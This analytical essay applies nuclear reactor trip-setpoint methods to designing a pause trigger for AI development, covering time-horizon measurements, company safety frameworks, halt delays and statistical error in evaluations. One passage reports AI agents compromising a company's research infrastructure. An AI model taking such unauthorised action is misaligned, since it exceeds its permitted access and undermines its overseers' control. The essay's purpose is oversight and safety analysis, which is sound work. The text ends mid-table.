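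In 1990 the NRC asked plants to remove transmitters in the suspect lots from their reactor protection systems and to watch the rest for drift, slow response and changes in noise. In 1992 it required plants to replace older transmitters of the affected models, or monitor them monthly, in trip systems that normally operate above 1,500 psi. Plants could justify a longer monitoring interval for transmitters past the psi-month threshold. In the 1992 supplement, the NRC warned that the normal calibration interval might be too long to detect a leak.

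Rosemount changed its manufacturing process in July 1989, and by the end of 1992 only one transmitter made after the change had failed from oil loss. The change did not eliminate low oil, though. In 1994 the NRC recorded six failures among newer transmitters, three of them from broken fill tubes, a different fault. Failures still fell significantly after the 1992 supplement, and the NRC closed the matter in *Issue 176* without new requirements.

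### Unknown causes that calibration can detect

An allowance can cover an error that nobody understands, as long as the error appears in the data. Tuley's 2003 calculation for Diablo Canyon has an example in a different channel, which measures high water level in the pressurizer. Calibration records gave a drift allowance of 5 percent of span, well above the transmitters' normal drift. PG&E and Westinghouse judged that the way the system was installed caused much of the difference, but they still used the full 5 percent.

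The strongest argument for basing allowances on plant records instead of a manufacturer's specification is that the records include the effects of unidentified causes, as long as those causes operate during calibration and keep behaving the same way. The steam generator plate failed the first condition because it affected the reading only at high steam flow. A new oil leak fails the second because past drift in a healthy transmitter does not predict it.

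Engineers can include an allowance for a known kind of error even when they have only a rough estimate of its size, as with the mPower allowance for the sensor's environment. The calculation has no allowance for an unlisted error, and applying a stricter statistical criterion to the other errors does not add one. Better modelling can find an unlisted error in advance, as Westinghouse's did. Otherwise, plants depend on operating experience, on different measurements of the same condition, or on having more margin than the calculation requires.

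### Using different measurements

The plate affected all three narrow-range channels in the same way, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Comparing identical channels did reveal the oil leaks at Millstone, because those transmitters failed at different times.

The wide-range instrument at Diablo Canyon was only partly independent. It was positioned above the plate, like the narrow-range instruments, so the same false pressure acted on it. But its range was about four times as large, so an error of 9 percent on the narrow scale was only about 2 percent on the wide one, which was small enough for the instrument to show that the water was far too low. At first, PG&E's staff assumed that the wide-range instrument was faulty because they trusted it less. A second measurement is useful only if people investigate a disagreement before deciding which reading to believe.

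Trips that measure a different variable can act without anyone having to interpret a disagreement. The backup trips at Diablo Canyon used temperature and would have worked despite the error in the level measurement. In the 1990 bulletin, the NRC suggested that plants consider such trips when justifying continued operation with suspect transmitters. But a backup may act later, as it would have at Diablo Canyon, so someone has to check that it still acts early enough.

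Diablo Canyon installed its current transmitters in 1991, but no event challenged its low-level trip until 2002, so years of operation had revealed nothing about the plate. An AI pause trigger that rarely came close to causing a pause would likewise be slow to reveal errors missing from its calculation.

Spare margin works immediately, even if no one knows what is wrong, but nobody can calculate how much is enough. In the mPower channel, an error of 9 percent of span would be 99 psi, which is more than the 86.4 psi between the nominal setpoint and the analytical limit.

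## The quantity and the limit for an AI pause trigger

A reactor's safety limits protect barriers of known strength. AI development has no such barrier, so the designer of a pause trigger must first decide what to use as the safety limit and the analytical limit.

One possible safety limit is the level of capability beyond which a developer can no longer show that its safeguards work, for example because AI systems do research faster than people can check it. The analytical limit would then be a lower level, at which a halt has to begin so that capability does not pass the safety limit while people decide on the halt and carry it out.

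Nobody knows where that safety limit is. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests an upper bound at full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. The company wrote that it does not yet know how to get there safely. But the danger could begin earlier. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, objected that a February risk report by the AI company Anthropic overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI fully automated research. The limit would also rise as safeguards improved, so it could not stay fixed for decades like the pressure limit of a steel vessel.

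### Four quantities to measure

**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count it accurately and estimate it before a training run starts, so a compute trigger could act with almost no delay and might also serve as a fallback. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example in which algorithmic efficiency triples in a year. At that rate, a model trained three years from now with compute just below a fixed threshold would be equivalent to one trained today with 27 times as much.

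**Time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent version. In a January 2026 update, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a later figure of 129 days, with a 95 percent interval from 104 to 158.

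METR is running out of tasks that are hard enough. It lists Claude Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of about 12 hours, but Metavert noted in October 2026 that METR lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without one. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warned that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A trigger set at a time horizon of several weeks would currently be like a pressure trip set above the sensor's range.

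**The share of research tasks that AI completes unaided** is closer to the process that people worry about. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) put this share at 46 percent in October, up from 23 percent in March, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code that serves models. With equal numbers of each, the share would be 52 percent. If four-fifths of the tasks were monitoring, it would be 68 percent, even though the agents had not improved.

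**Measured speed-up** compares the current pace of AI progress with its pace before AI did much of the research. It is the most direct measure of runaway progress, but it is slow because evaluators need several models to establish a trend, and by then the research behind those models is over.

### What the companies have adopted

Anthropic's policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated AI research:

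- Its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI progress accelerates dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The policy defines dramatic acceleration as a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two would at the baseline rate. Anthropic must "observe or expect" this doubling relative to both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

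In nuclear terms, this threshold is an alarm rather than a trip, because crossing it does not require Anthropic to pause. The company plans to run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, assess its models' alignment systematically, and publish its findings for outside review. It recommends that every developer at this level make a strong argument that its models will not cause a catastrophe, but does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

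Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP were closer to a trip. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reasonable argument against a pause by one company, but it leaves open what would make several companies stop together. Anthropic has adopted some commitments that depend on its competitors doing the same, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company is preparing a policy framework on the speed of development.

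OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework comes closest to a pause trigger. Its "High" threshold for self-improvement is a model that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would, and crossing it calls for tighter security. The "Critical" threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Requiring the speed-up to last for months guards against a false alarm, but three months of waiting at five times the 2024 pace would allow 15 months' worth of progress.

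The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress and another for models that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost. At both levels, the framework calls for stronger security and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptable) before release or large-scale internal use.

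None of these frameworks derives its threshold from a simulation of what would happen next. A doubling or a fivefold speed-up is a round number that was judged serious. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It can also change the thresholds itself. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new threshold for AI research among the changes. A reactor's owner can also change setpoints, but only through a licence amendment or under rules that the NRC has approved.

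### How far the measures diverge

Recent figures from the three companies give very different impressions of how close AI is to such a threshold:

| Company | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unaided completion of two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time per workday of human labour | 3.1 workdays in mid-August |
| Google DeepMind | Speed of its own AI progress | No significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its code |
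| Anthropic | Growth of a capability index, compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 times |

The Google DeepMind result comes from Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), which also reports that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. This is consistent with OpenAI's figures, because writing code is only part of research. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with its measures of activity.

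The Anthropic figure comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the data, and falls to 1.4 when they include other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once it included recent internal models. A trigger that used only public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

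Another problem with a capability index is that one point may not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale, whereas one psi is the same amount of pressure at 500 psi as at 2,000. If models gained 10 points last year and 20 this year, progress doubled only if the later points represent as much progress as the earlier ones.

Even a real speed-up can have several causes. In an earlier article, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether a much larger model had brought future capabilities forward, in which case the rate of progress would fall back. He thought this more plausible at the time than a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. METR now attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. A trigger has to distinguish these causes because only the feedback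 loop would make later progress faster still.

### The missing transient analysis

Researchers would need a model to test a trial value for an AI trigger the way accident analysts test one for a reactor trip. The model would start from a measured quantity, such as OpenAI's 46 percent, and predict how fast capability would grow afterwards. Without such a model, a halt at 46 percent could come far too late or years too early.

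Part of that model is simple arithmetic. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work instantly and people still have to do the rest at their old speed, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

If coding takes 30 percent of researchers' time and AI reduces that to nothing, research goes only 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Kwa, a METR researcher, similarly argues that code output can at most double if other work used to take half the time and remains a strict bottleneck. Large gains in coding can therefore have a modest effect on progress, as at Google DeepMind.

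OpenAI's figure of 0.46 is the wrong input for the formula, which would turn it into a speed-up of 1.85. The figure covers tasks of one length that researchers chose to give to agents, rather than all research. The formula also leaves out compute, which limits how many experiments a company can run, however quickly its agents write them.

The harder part is the feedback. Let *S* be the quality of AI software and *R* the total research effort so far, both in suitable units, and suppose that each doubling of *R* doubles *S* a total of *r* times:

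*S* = *R*^*r*

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, the effort added each month is proportional to *S*:

d*R*/d*t* = *k* × *S* = *k* × *R*^*r*

Solving this equation shows how each doubling of *S* compares with the one before:

time for next doubling / time for previous doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last until something else limits progress. If *r* is less than 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the work.

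Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, used a more detailed model of this kind, with *r* starting anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. In the simple equation, those values have very different effects:

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long |
| 1.0 | The same |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long |
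| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long |

Davidson and Houlden guessed that full automation of AI research had about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress within months.

These models cannot yet replace a transient analysis. In the AP1000 startup case, analysts knew that Doppler feedback would slow the chain reaction, so they could deliberately assume a weak value for it. For AI, the plausible range runs from feedback too weak to keep progress from slowing to feedback strong enough to speed it up. Using *r* = 3.6 to be safe might place the trigger below the level of models already in use, much as a tolerance interval based on two transmitters put the mPower setpoint below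 normal operating pressure.

Davidson and Houlden's model also starts at full automation, while a useful trigger would have to act earlier, when people and AI still share the work. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, so the equations can't be checked against one.

The models are still useful for deciding what to measure. The value of *r* matters so much that better evidence on it would improve a trigger more than a more precise benchmark score would. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR looked for signs of diminishing returns at Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found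 most informative.

### Delay before a halt

A trip takes about two seconds from the crossing until the control rods begin to fall. An AI halt would take much longer, mostly because of the time needed to notice the crossing:

1. The company starts using a new model in its own research, often before releasing it.
2. Evaluators collect enough results to measure the effect.
3. Managers or regulators decide whether the trigger condition has occurred.
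4. Staff stop the training runs and research that the trigger covers.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. If a crossing occurred just after one report's coverage date, up to seven months could pass before the next report described it. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but the model's first use doesn't start that 30-day period.

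Events in 2026 give a rough idea of the delay in practice. In August, Anthropic reported that AI had accelerated its progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

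*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. If the crossing happened by July 15, Anthropic took at least 118 days to recognize it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards a later crossing, so the true delay may have been shorter. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

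Anthropic based its November decision on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Using a forecast resembles the lead-lag compensation in a temperature trip, which acts on where the signal is heading. It can save months, but it also magnifies errors in the trend. The public cannot judge how large those errors might be, because Anthropic did not let METR publish the forecasts METR had seen.

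### Growth during the delay

The formula is the same as for neutron power. If a quantity doubles every *T* months and a halt takes *D* months, the quantity grows by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*)

METR's figure of 129 days for the time horizon is close to *T* = 4 months. Anthropic's example of compute and efficiency growing ninefold in a year gives a similar doubling time of 3.8 months. For *D*, an assessment as long as METR's 11 weeks, plus two weeks to decide and stop, comes to about three months. The growth is then

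2^(3/4) = 1.68

If the safety limit were a time horizon of 100 hours, the halt would have to start at 100 / 1.68 ≈ 59 hours. This would be the analytical limit, and the allowance for measurement error would be subtracted from it.

The calculation assumes that *T* stays constant, but a trigger for runaway progress has to work when *T* is shrinking. If the doubling time falls steadily from *T*₀ to *T*₁ during the delay, then

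number of doublings = *D* × ln(*T*₀/*T*₁) / (*T*₀ − *T*₁)

For a three-month delay, the results are:

| Doubling time during the delay | Growth factor | Analytical limit for a 100-hour safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months throughout | 1.68 | 59 hours |
| Falls from 4 months to 2 | 2.06 | 49 hours |
| Falls from 4 months to 1 | 2.61 | 38 hours |
| 2 months throughout | 2.83 | 35 hours |
| 1 month throughout | 8.00 | 12.5 hours |

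The row for two months matters most for a threshold like Anthropic's. Doubling the rate of progress halves the doubling time, so a company that crosses this threshold after years at *T* = 4 is already at *T* = 2. Anyone who calculated the margin from the old trend would expect growth by a factor of 1.68 during the delay, but the actual factor would be 2.83.

Shortening the delay helps more as progress gets faster. At a doubling time of one month, cutting *D* from three months to one reduces the growth from a factor of 8 to a factor of 2. The best way to save time is probably to measure and decide faster. OpenAI showed in July 2026 that a company can stop training quickly. After discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

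A halt also has to cover enough of the research to slow the measured quantity. In August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities, and restricted work on it to more secure environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that decline. If those other models can also speed up AI research, a trigger that restricts only the model that set it off may have little effect on overall progress.

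A pause on releases has a similar gap. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause limits what outsiders can do with a new model, but it does not by itself stop the company from using that model to build the next one.

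## Statistical noise in AI evaluation scores

After allowing for the delay before a halt, designers must also subtract an allowance for measurement error from the analytical limit. Part of that error arises because a test contains a limited number of tasks, and an AI model may do better or worse on them by luck. Statisticians can use a well-understood model to calculate the likely size of this error, much as they do for an opinion poll of 1,000 voters.

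### The error in a pass rate

Suppose a model has probability *p* of passing a task picked at random from a very large set. Each pass scores 1 and each failure scores 0, so the average score is *p*. A pass is 1 − *p* above that average and a failure is *p* below it, so the variance of a single score is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

With *n* independent tasks, the variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*). The pass rate is the total score divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*²:

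standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The standard error is the standard deviation the pass rate would have if evaluators repeated the test many times with new tasks. Take OpenAI's October figure of 46 percent, and suppose for illustration that it came from 100 tasks:

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 100) = 0.0498

That is about 5 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or roughly ±10 points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 56 percent. The interval narrows slowly as the test grows:

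| Number of tasks | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10.0 | ±19.5 |
| 100 | 5.0 | ±9.8 |
| 400 | 2.5 | ±4.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | ±1.0 |

If each month's test had 100 tasks, the standard error of the difference between March's 23 percent and October's 46 percent would be 6.5 points. The rise is three and a half times that, so chance could hardly explain it. But 100 tasks would be too few to distinguish 46 percent from 50, and a trigger that depended on a difference of one percentage point would need thousands.

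*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out this kind of arithmetic for people who test language models and gives corrections for cases where the simple formula fails. Most later work concerns those cases, because the simple formula usually underestimates the error.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

A language model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each task several times. METR launches six runs per task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Extra runs average out the luck of individual attempts, but they do nothing about the luck of which tasks are in the test. Let *V*₁ be the variance of the success probability from one task to another, and *V*₂ the average variance between runs of the same task. With *k* runs of each task,

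variance of the pass rate = (*V*₁ + *V*₂/*k*) / *n*

On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. If it passes the inconsistent ones half the time, a test with 100 such tasks would have these errors:

| Calculation | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| One run per task | 5.0 |
| Six runs per task | 4.2 |
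| Unlimited runs per task | 4.1 |
| Six runs per task, wrongly counted as 600 independent results | 2.0 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make, and it halves the apparent error. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and found that all of a model's repeated runs on a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in only about 60 percent of cases.

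Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If so, a reported interval of ±10 points should be ±17 to ±25.

Tasks can also be related to each other. If five tasks use the same software library, a model that knows the library may pass all five. For families of *m* tasks whose results have a correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

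√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

With 100 tasks in 20 families of five and ρ = 0.5, the interval widens by a factor of √3, from ±10 points to ±17. Perry's engineers avoided the same problem by counting calibrations instead of readings.

Miller's correction measures how closely results agree within each family and adds that to the variance, whereas a common alternative assumes one typical correlation for every family. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that Miller's version remains correct when some families are much more repetitive than others. The software library in *evalci* (2026) uses simulation, drawing whole families at random instead of single results.

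Evaluators can check their error bars by testing the same model twice. The true difference is zero, so any difference between the scores is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes a null test of this kind. Such a test is the closest AI evaluation comes to bench-testing an instrument at a known pressure, but it checks only whether scores are repeatable, not whether they are accurate.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

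Suppose an old model passes 46 of 100 tasks and a new one passes 56. If evaluators had used a different set of tasks for each model, the standard error of the difference would be 7.0 points. The 95 percent interval for the improvement would run from −4 to +24, so the evaluators could not be sure that the new model was better.

If both models attempted the same 100 tasks, the evaluators can compare them task by task. Suppose the new model passed 12 tasks that the old one failed and failed 2 that the old one passed, for a net gain of 10 points. Both models got the same result on the other 86 tasks, so those tasks add almost nothing to the noise. The variance of the difference on one task is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, which gives a standard error of √(0.13/100) = 3.6 points and a 95% interval from +3 to +17 points.

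Wang (2025) showed that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages. In January, METR (2026) similarly noted that the error bars on its own chart are a bit smaller for comparisons between models than for each model alone.

Comparing two models on the same tasks can cancel the luck of task selection. This helps a trigger that depends on the rate of improvement, such as a doubling of the pace of progress, but not a trigger with a fixed threshold, which involves no second model.

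Standard statistical practices can also delay a pause trigger. The *evalci* library adjusts for the number of comparisons, since someone who makes 20 of them will probably find a "significant" difference by chance. This adjustment is sensible in a research paper, but it requires stronger evidence to report a difference, so a pause trigger that used it would take longer to act.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

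A time horizon takes more steps than a pass rate:

1. Skilled people attempt each task under timed conditions, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length, as happened for 29 percent of the tasks.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
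3. Analysts fit a curve that relates the chance of success to task length.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is a logistic function. For a task of length *t*, the chance of success is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50 percent time horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The analysts choose the values of *h* and β that make the observed results most likely, and give each task in a large family less weight. The 80 percent time horizon follows from the same curve as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

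To calculate the confidence interval, a computer repeatedly draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks. It fits a new curve to each selection, and the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons form the interval. Sampling at all three levels accounts for related tasks and repeated runs.

A shallow curve makes the horizon hard to estimate precisely. For example, a model with *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6 passes 80 percent of tasks that take 1.2 hours, 50 percent at 12 hours and 40 percent at 24 hours. If lucky task selection raised its success rate at 12 hours from 50 to 60 percent, and the rest of the curve moved with it, the estimated horizon would nearly double, to 23.6 hours.

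### Why the interval widens near the top

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on METR's chart in March 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 5.5 times the estimate, and the lower bound is less than half of it.

Estimating a model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50 percent, requires plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. When a model passes most of them, analysts can tell that its horizon is long but can't estimate it precisely, because horizons of 15 and 60 hours would produce similar results on these tasks.

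There have never been many long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were advancing. With 14 independent tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for a pass rate near 50 percent is about ±26 percentage points.

Near the top of the suite, a few results or a small change in method can move the estimate a long way. METR tried several on Claude Opus 4.6:

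- Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced its horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of research tasks on which it had done very well.
- Other reasonable curves gave 50 percent horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.
- Replacing all its failures on tasks under 15 minutes with passes reduced the horizon from 12 hours to 9.

In the last result, a strictly better performance produced a lower reading, which is an odd property for a trigger. This happened because failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50 percent for longer.

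In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The remedy is harder tasks, and the November update by Kinniment and colleagues added some that would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

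### The noise margin as a setpoint

Errors in a time horizon are multiplicative, so the setpoint formula works better with logarithms. Let *A* be the analytical limit, *S* the trigger, and *u* the upper bound of the interval divided by the estimate. Then

log *S* = log *A* − log *u*, or *S* = *A* / *u*

If the upper bound is four times the estimate, the trigger must be set at a quarter of the limit. If the estimate is exactly right, the trigger then acts two doublings early, which is eight months at a doubling time of four months.

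In the earlier example, a safety limit of 100 hours and a three-month delay gave an analytical limit of 59 hours. Dividing that by 4 would put the trigger at about 15 hours.

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wider than that. If the same relative width applied at other horizons, the trigger value would depend heavily on which end of the interval the designers used:

| The trigger acts when | Measured horizon at that point | Timing if the estimate is right |
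|---|---|---|
| The upper bound reaches 59 hours | 10.7 hours | 9.8 months early |
| The estimate reaches 59 hours | 59 hours | On time |
| The lower bound reaches 59 hours | 134 hours | 4.7 months late |

Claude Opus 4.6 would already have set off the trigger under the first rule. A company that insisted on statistical proof that a model had crossed the limit would be using the third rule. The two rules give trigger dates more than 14 months apart for the same data and limit. Reactor practice corresponds to the first rule, because the licensee must show that the trip will act in time despite its error.

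The margin in doublings depends only on the noise, so it represents fewer months of progress as progress speeds up. If capability doubled every two months, a factor-of-four margin would represent four months of progress instead of eight. But faster progress means more of the limit must be set aside for the delay before a halt.

The doubling time is known much better than the horizons themselves. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates it at about 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1, so two doublings would take between 7.4 and 10.2 months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged.

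The choice of tasks matters more. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, close to the edge of the old estimate's interval.

### What an early trigger costs

Halting eight months before the limit delays useful systems and may let developers outside the agreement catch up. A trigger that acts well before any visible danger may also lose support, and its owners may be tempted to raise it, just as operators of plants with frequent needless trips look for ways to move their setpoints.

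Leaving out the margin is also risky. Suppose designers set the trigger at 59 hours and the model's true horizon is four times the measured one. The true horizon is then 236 hours when the trigger acts, and it reaches about 400 hours, four times the safety limit, after a three-month delay.

The right margin depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Let a month late cost as much as *k* months early, and let *q* be the chance that the trigger acts late. Moving the trigger one day earlier wastes a day if it was already early enough, which has probability 1 − *q*. If it would have been late, the change saves the equivalent of *k* days. The two balance when *kq* = 1 − *q*, so

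*q* = 1 / (1 + *k*)

Assume that the logarithm of the true horizon follows a bell curve around the estimate, with 2.5 percent of it above four times the estimate. The best trigger for different values of *k* is then:

| One month late is as bad as | Chance of acting late | Trigger as a share of the limit | Months early, at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month early | 50% | 100% | 0 |
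| 9 months early | 10% | 40% | 5.2 |
| 39 months early | 2.5% | 25% | 8.0 |
| 999 months early | 0.1% | 11% | 12.6 |

Accepting the eight-month margin therefore means treating a halt one month late as about 39 times as bad as a halt one month early. That ratio seems modest if the limit marks the point where safeguards stop working. Developers can end an early halt once they have better measurements, but they may not be able to undo the consequences of a late one. The calculation also assumes that each additional month of delay does the same harm. If each month does more harm than the last, the margin should be larger.

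Another option is to reduce the noise. Shrinking the factor from four to two would save four months but require about four times as many independent tasks. Going from 25 tasks of 40 hours each to 100, with four human attempts at every new task, would take 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six person-years. Designing the tasks would add to that, and some attempts would fail. The work still looks like a smaller sacrifice than four months of a leading company's progress.

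### What the 95 percent refers to

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the uncertainty in one model's average horizon across tasks like METR's. This is different from the 95/95 criterion for reactor instruments. An equivalent 95/95 statement for a model would have to cover the differences between kinds of work, much as a tolerance interval covers individual transmitters and not just their average.

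Suppose a model's horizon varies between kinds of research work with a standard deviation of one doubling. If evaluators test 80 kinds, they can estimate the average horizon to within a factor of about 1.17. But the horizons for 95 percent of individual kinds fall within a factor of 3.9 of that average, and more testing would shrink only the first factor. Which factor matters depends on how the danger arises. If AI could speed up research greatly by excelling at one kind of work, the trigger must be based on the longest horizons, because the average will be too low.

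The real spread may be far larger than one doubling. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its mostly software and research tasks.

The percentage also depends on how the tasks were selected. Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, and the bootstrap simulates drawing new task families from that distribution. METR designed self-contained tasks that software could score, rather than drawing them at random from an AI company's work, so the interval applies only to tasks of that kind. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80 percent success, horizons projected from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work.

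Even for tasks like METR's, the interval leaves out some errors. It treats the human times as exact, although METR estimates that one person's time on a task can easily be three times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, which is dangerous for a trigger because it means the published figures are too low. METR's own checks, however, mostly gave shorter 50 percent horizons.

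The shape of the curve relating difficulty to task length is another assumption. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the shape from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. For some models with horizons in that range, their estimates fell outside METR's published 95 percent intervals. They also found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by 10. A margin of two doublings may therefore represent much more capability in one part of the scale than in another, and nobody yet knows how much it represents for tasks that take weeks.

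Harder tasks take more effort to build and run, so evaluators may have fewer of them. METR (2026) used five when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September, including a contest in training a small language model and a dataset of conceptual arguments. Each can yield many results, but together they sample only five kinds of work. If METR had drawn the five at random from all the work that matters, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one came from the 5 percent of that work where the model's horizon is longest.

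## Systematic errors in measuring AI capability

Running more tasks reduces sampling error, but not errors that push every run in the same direction. If evaluators give a model poor tools, 10,000 runs will produce a very precise score that is too low. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a pause trigger because they delay the pause, just as a high-pressure channel that reads low delays a reactor trip.

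| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
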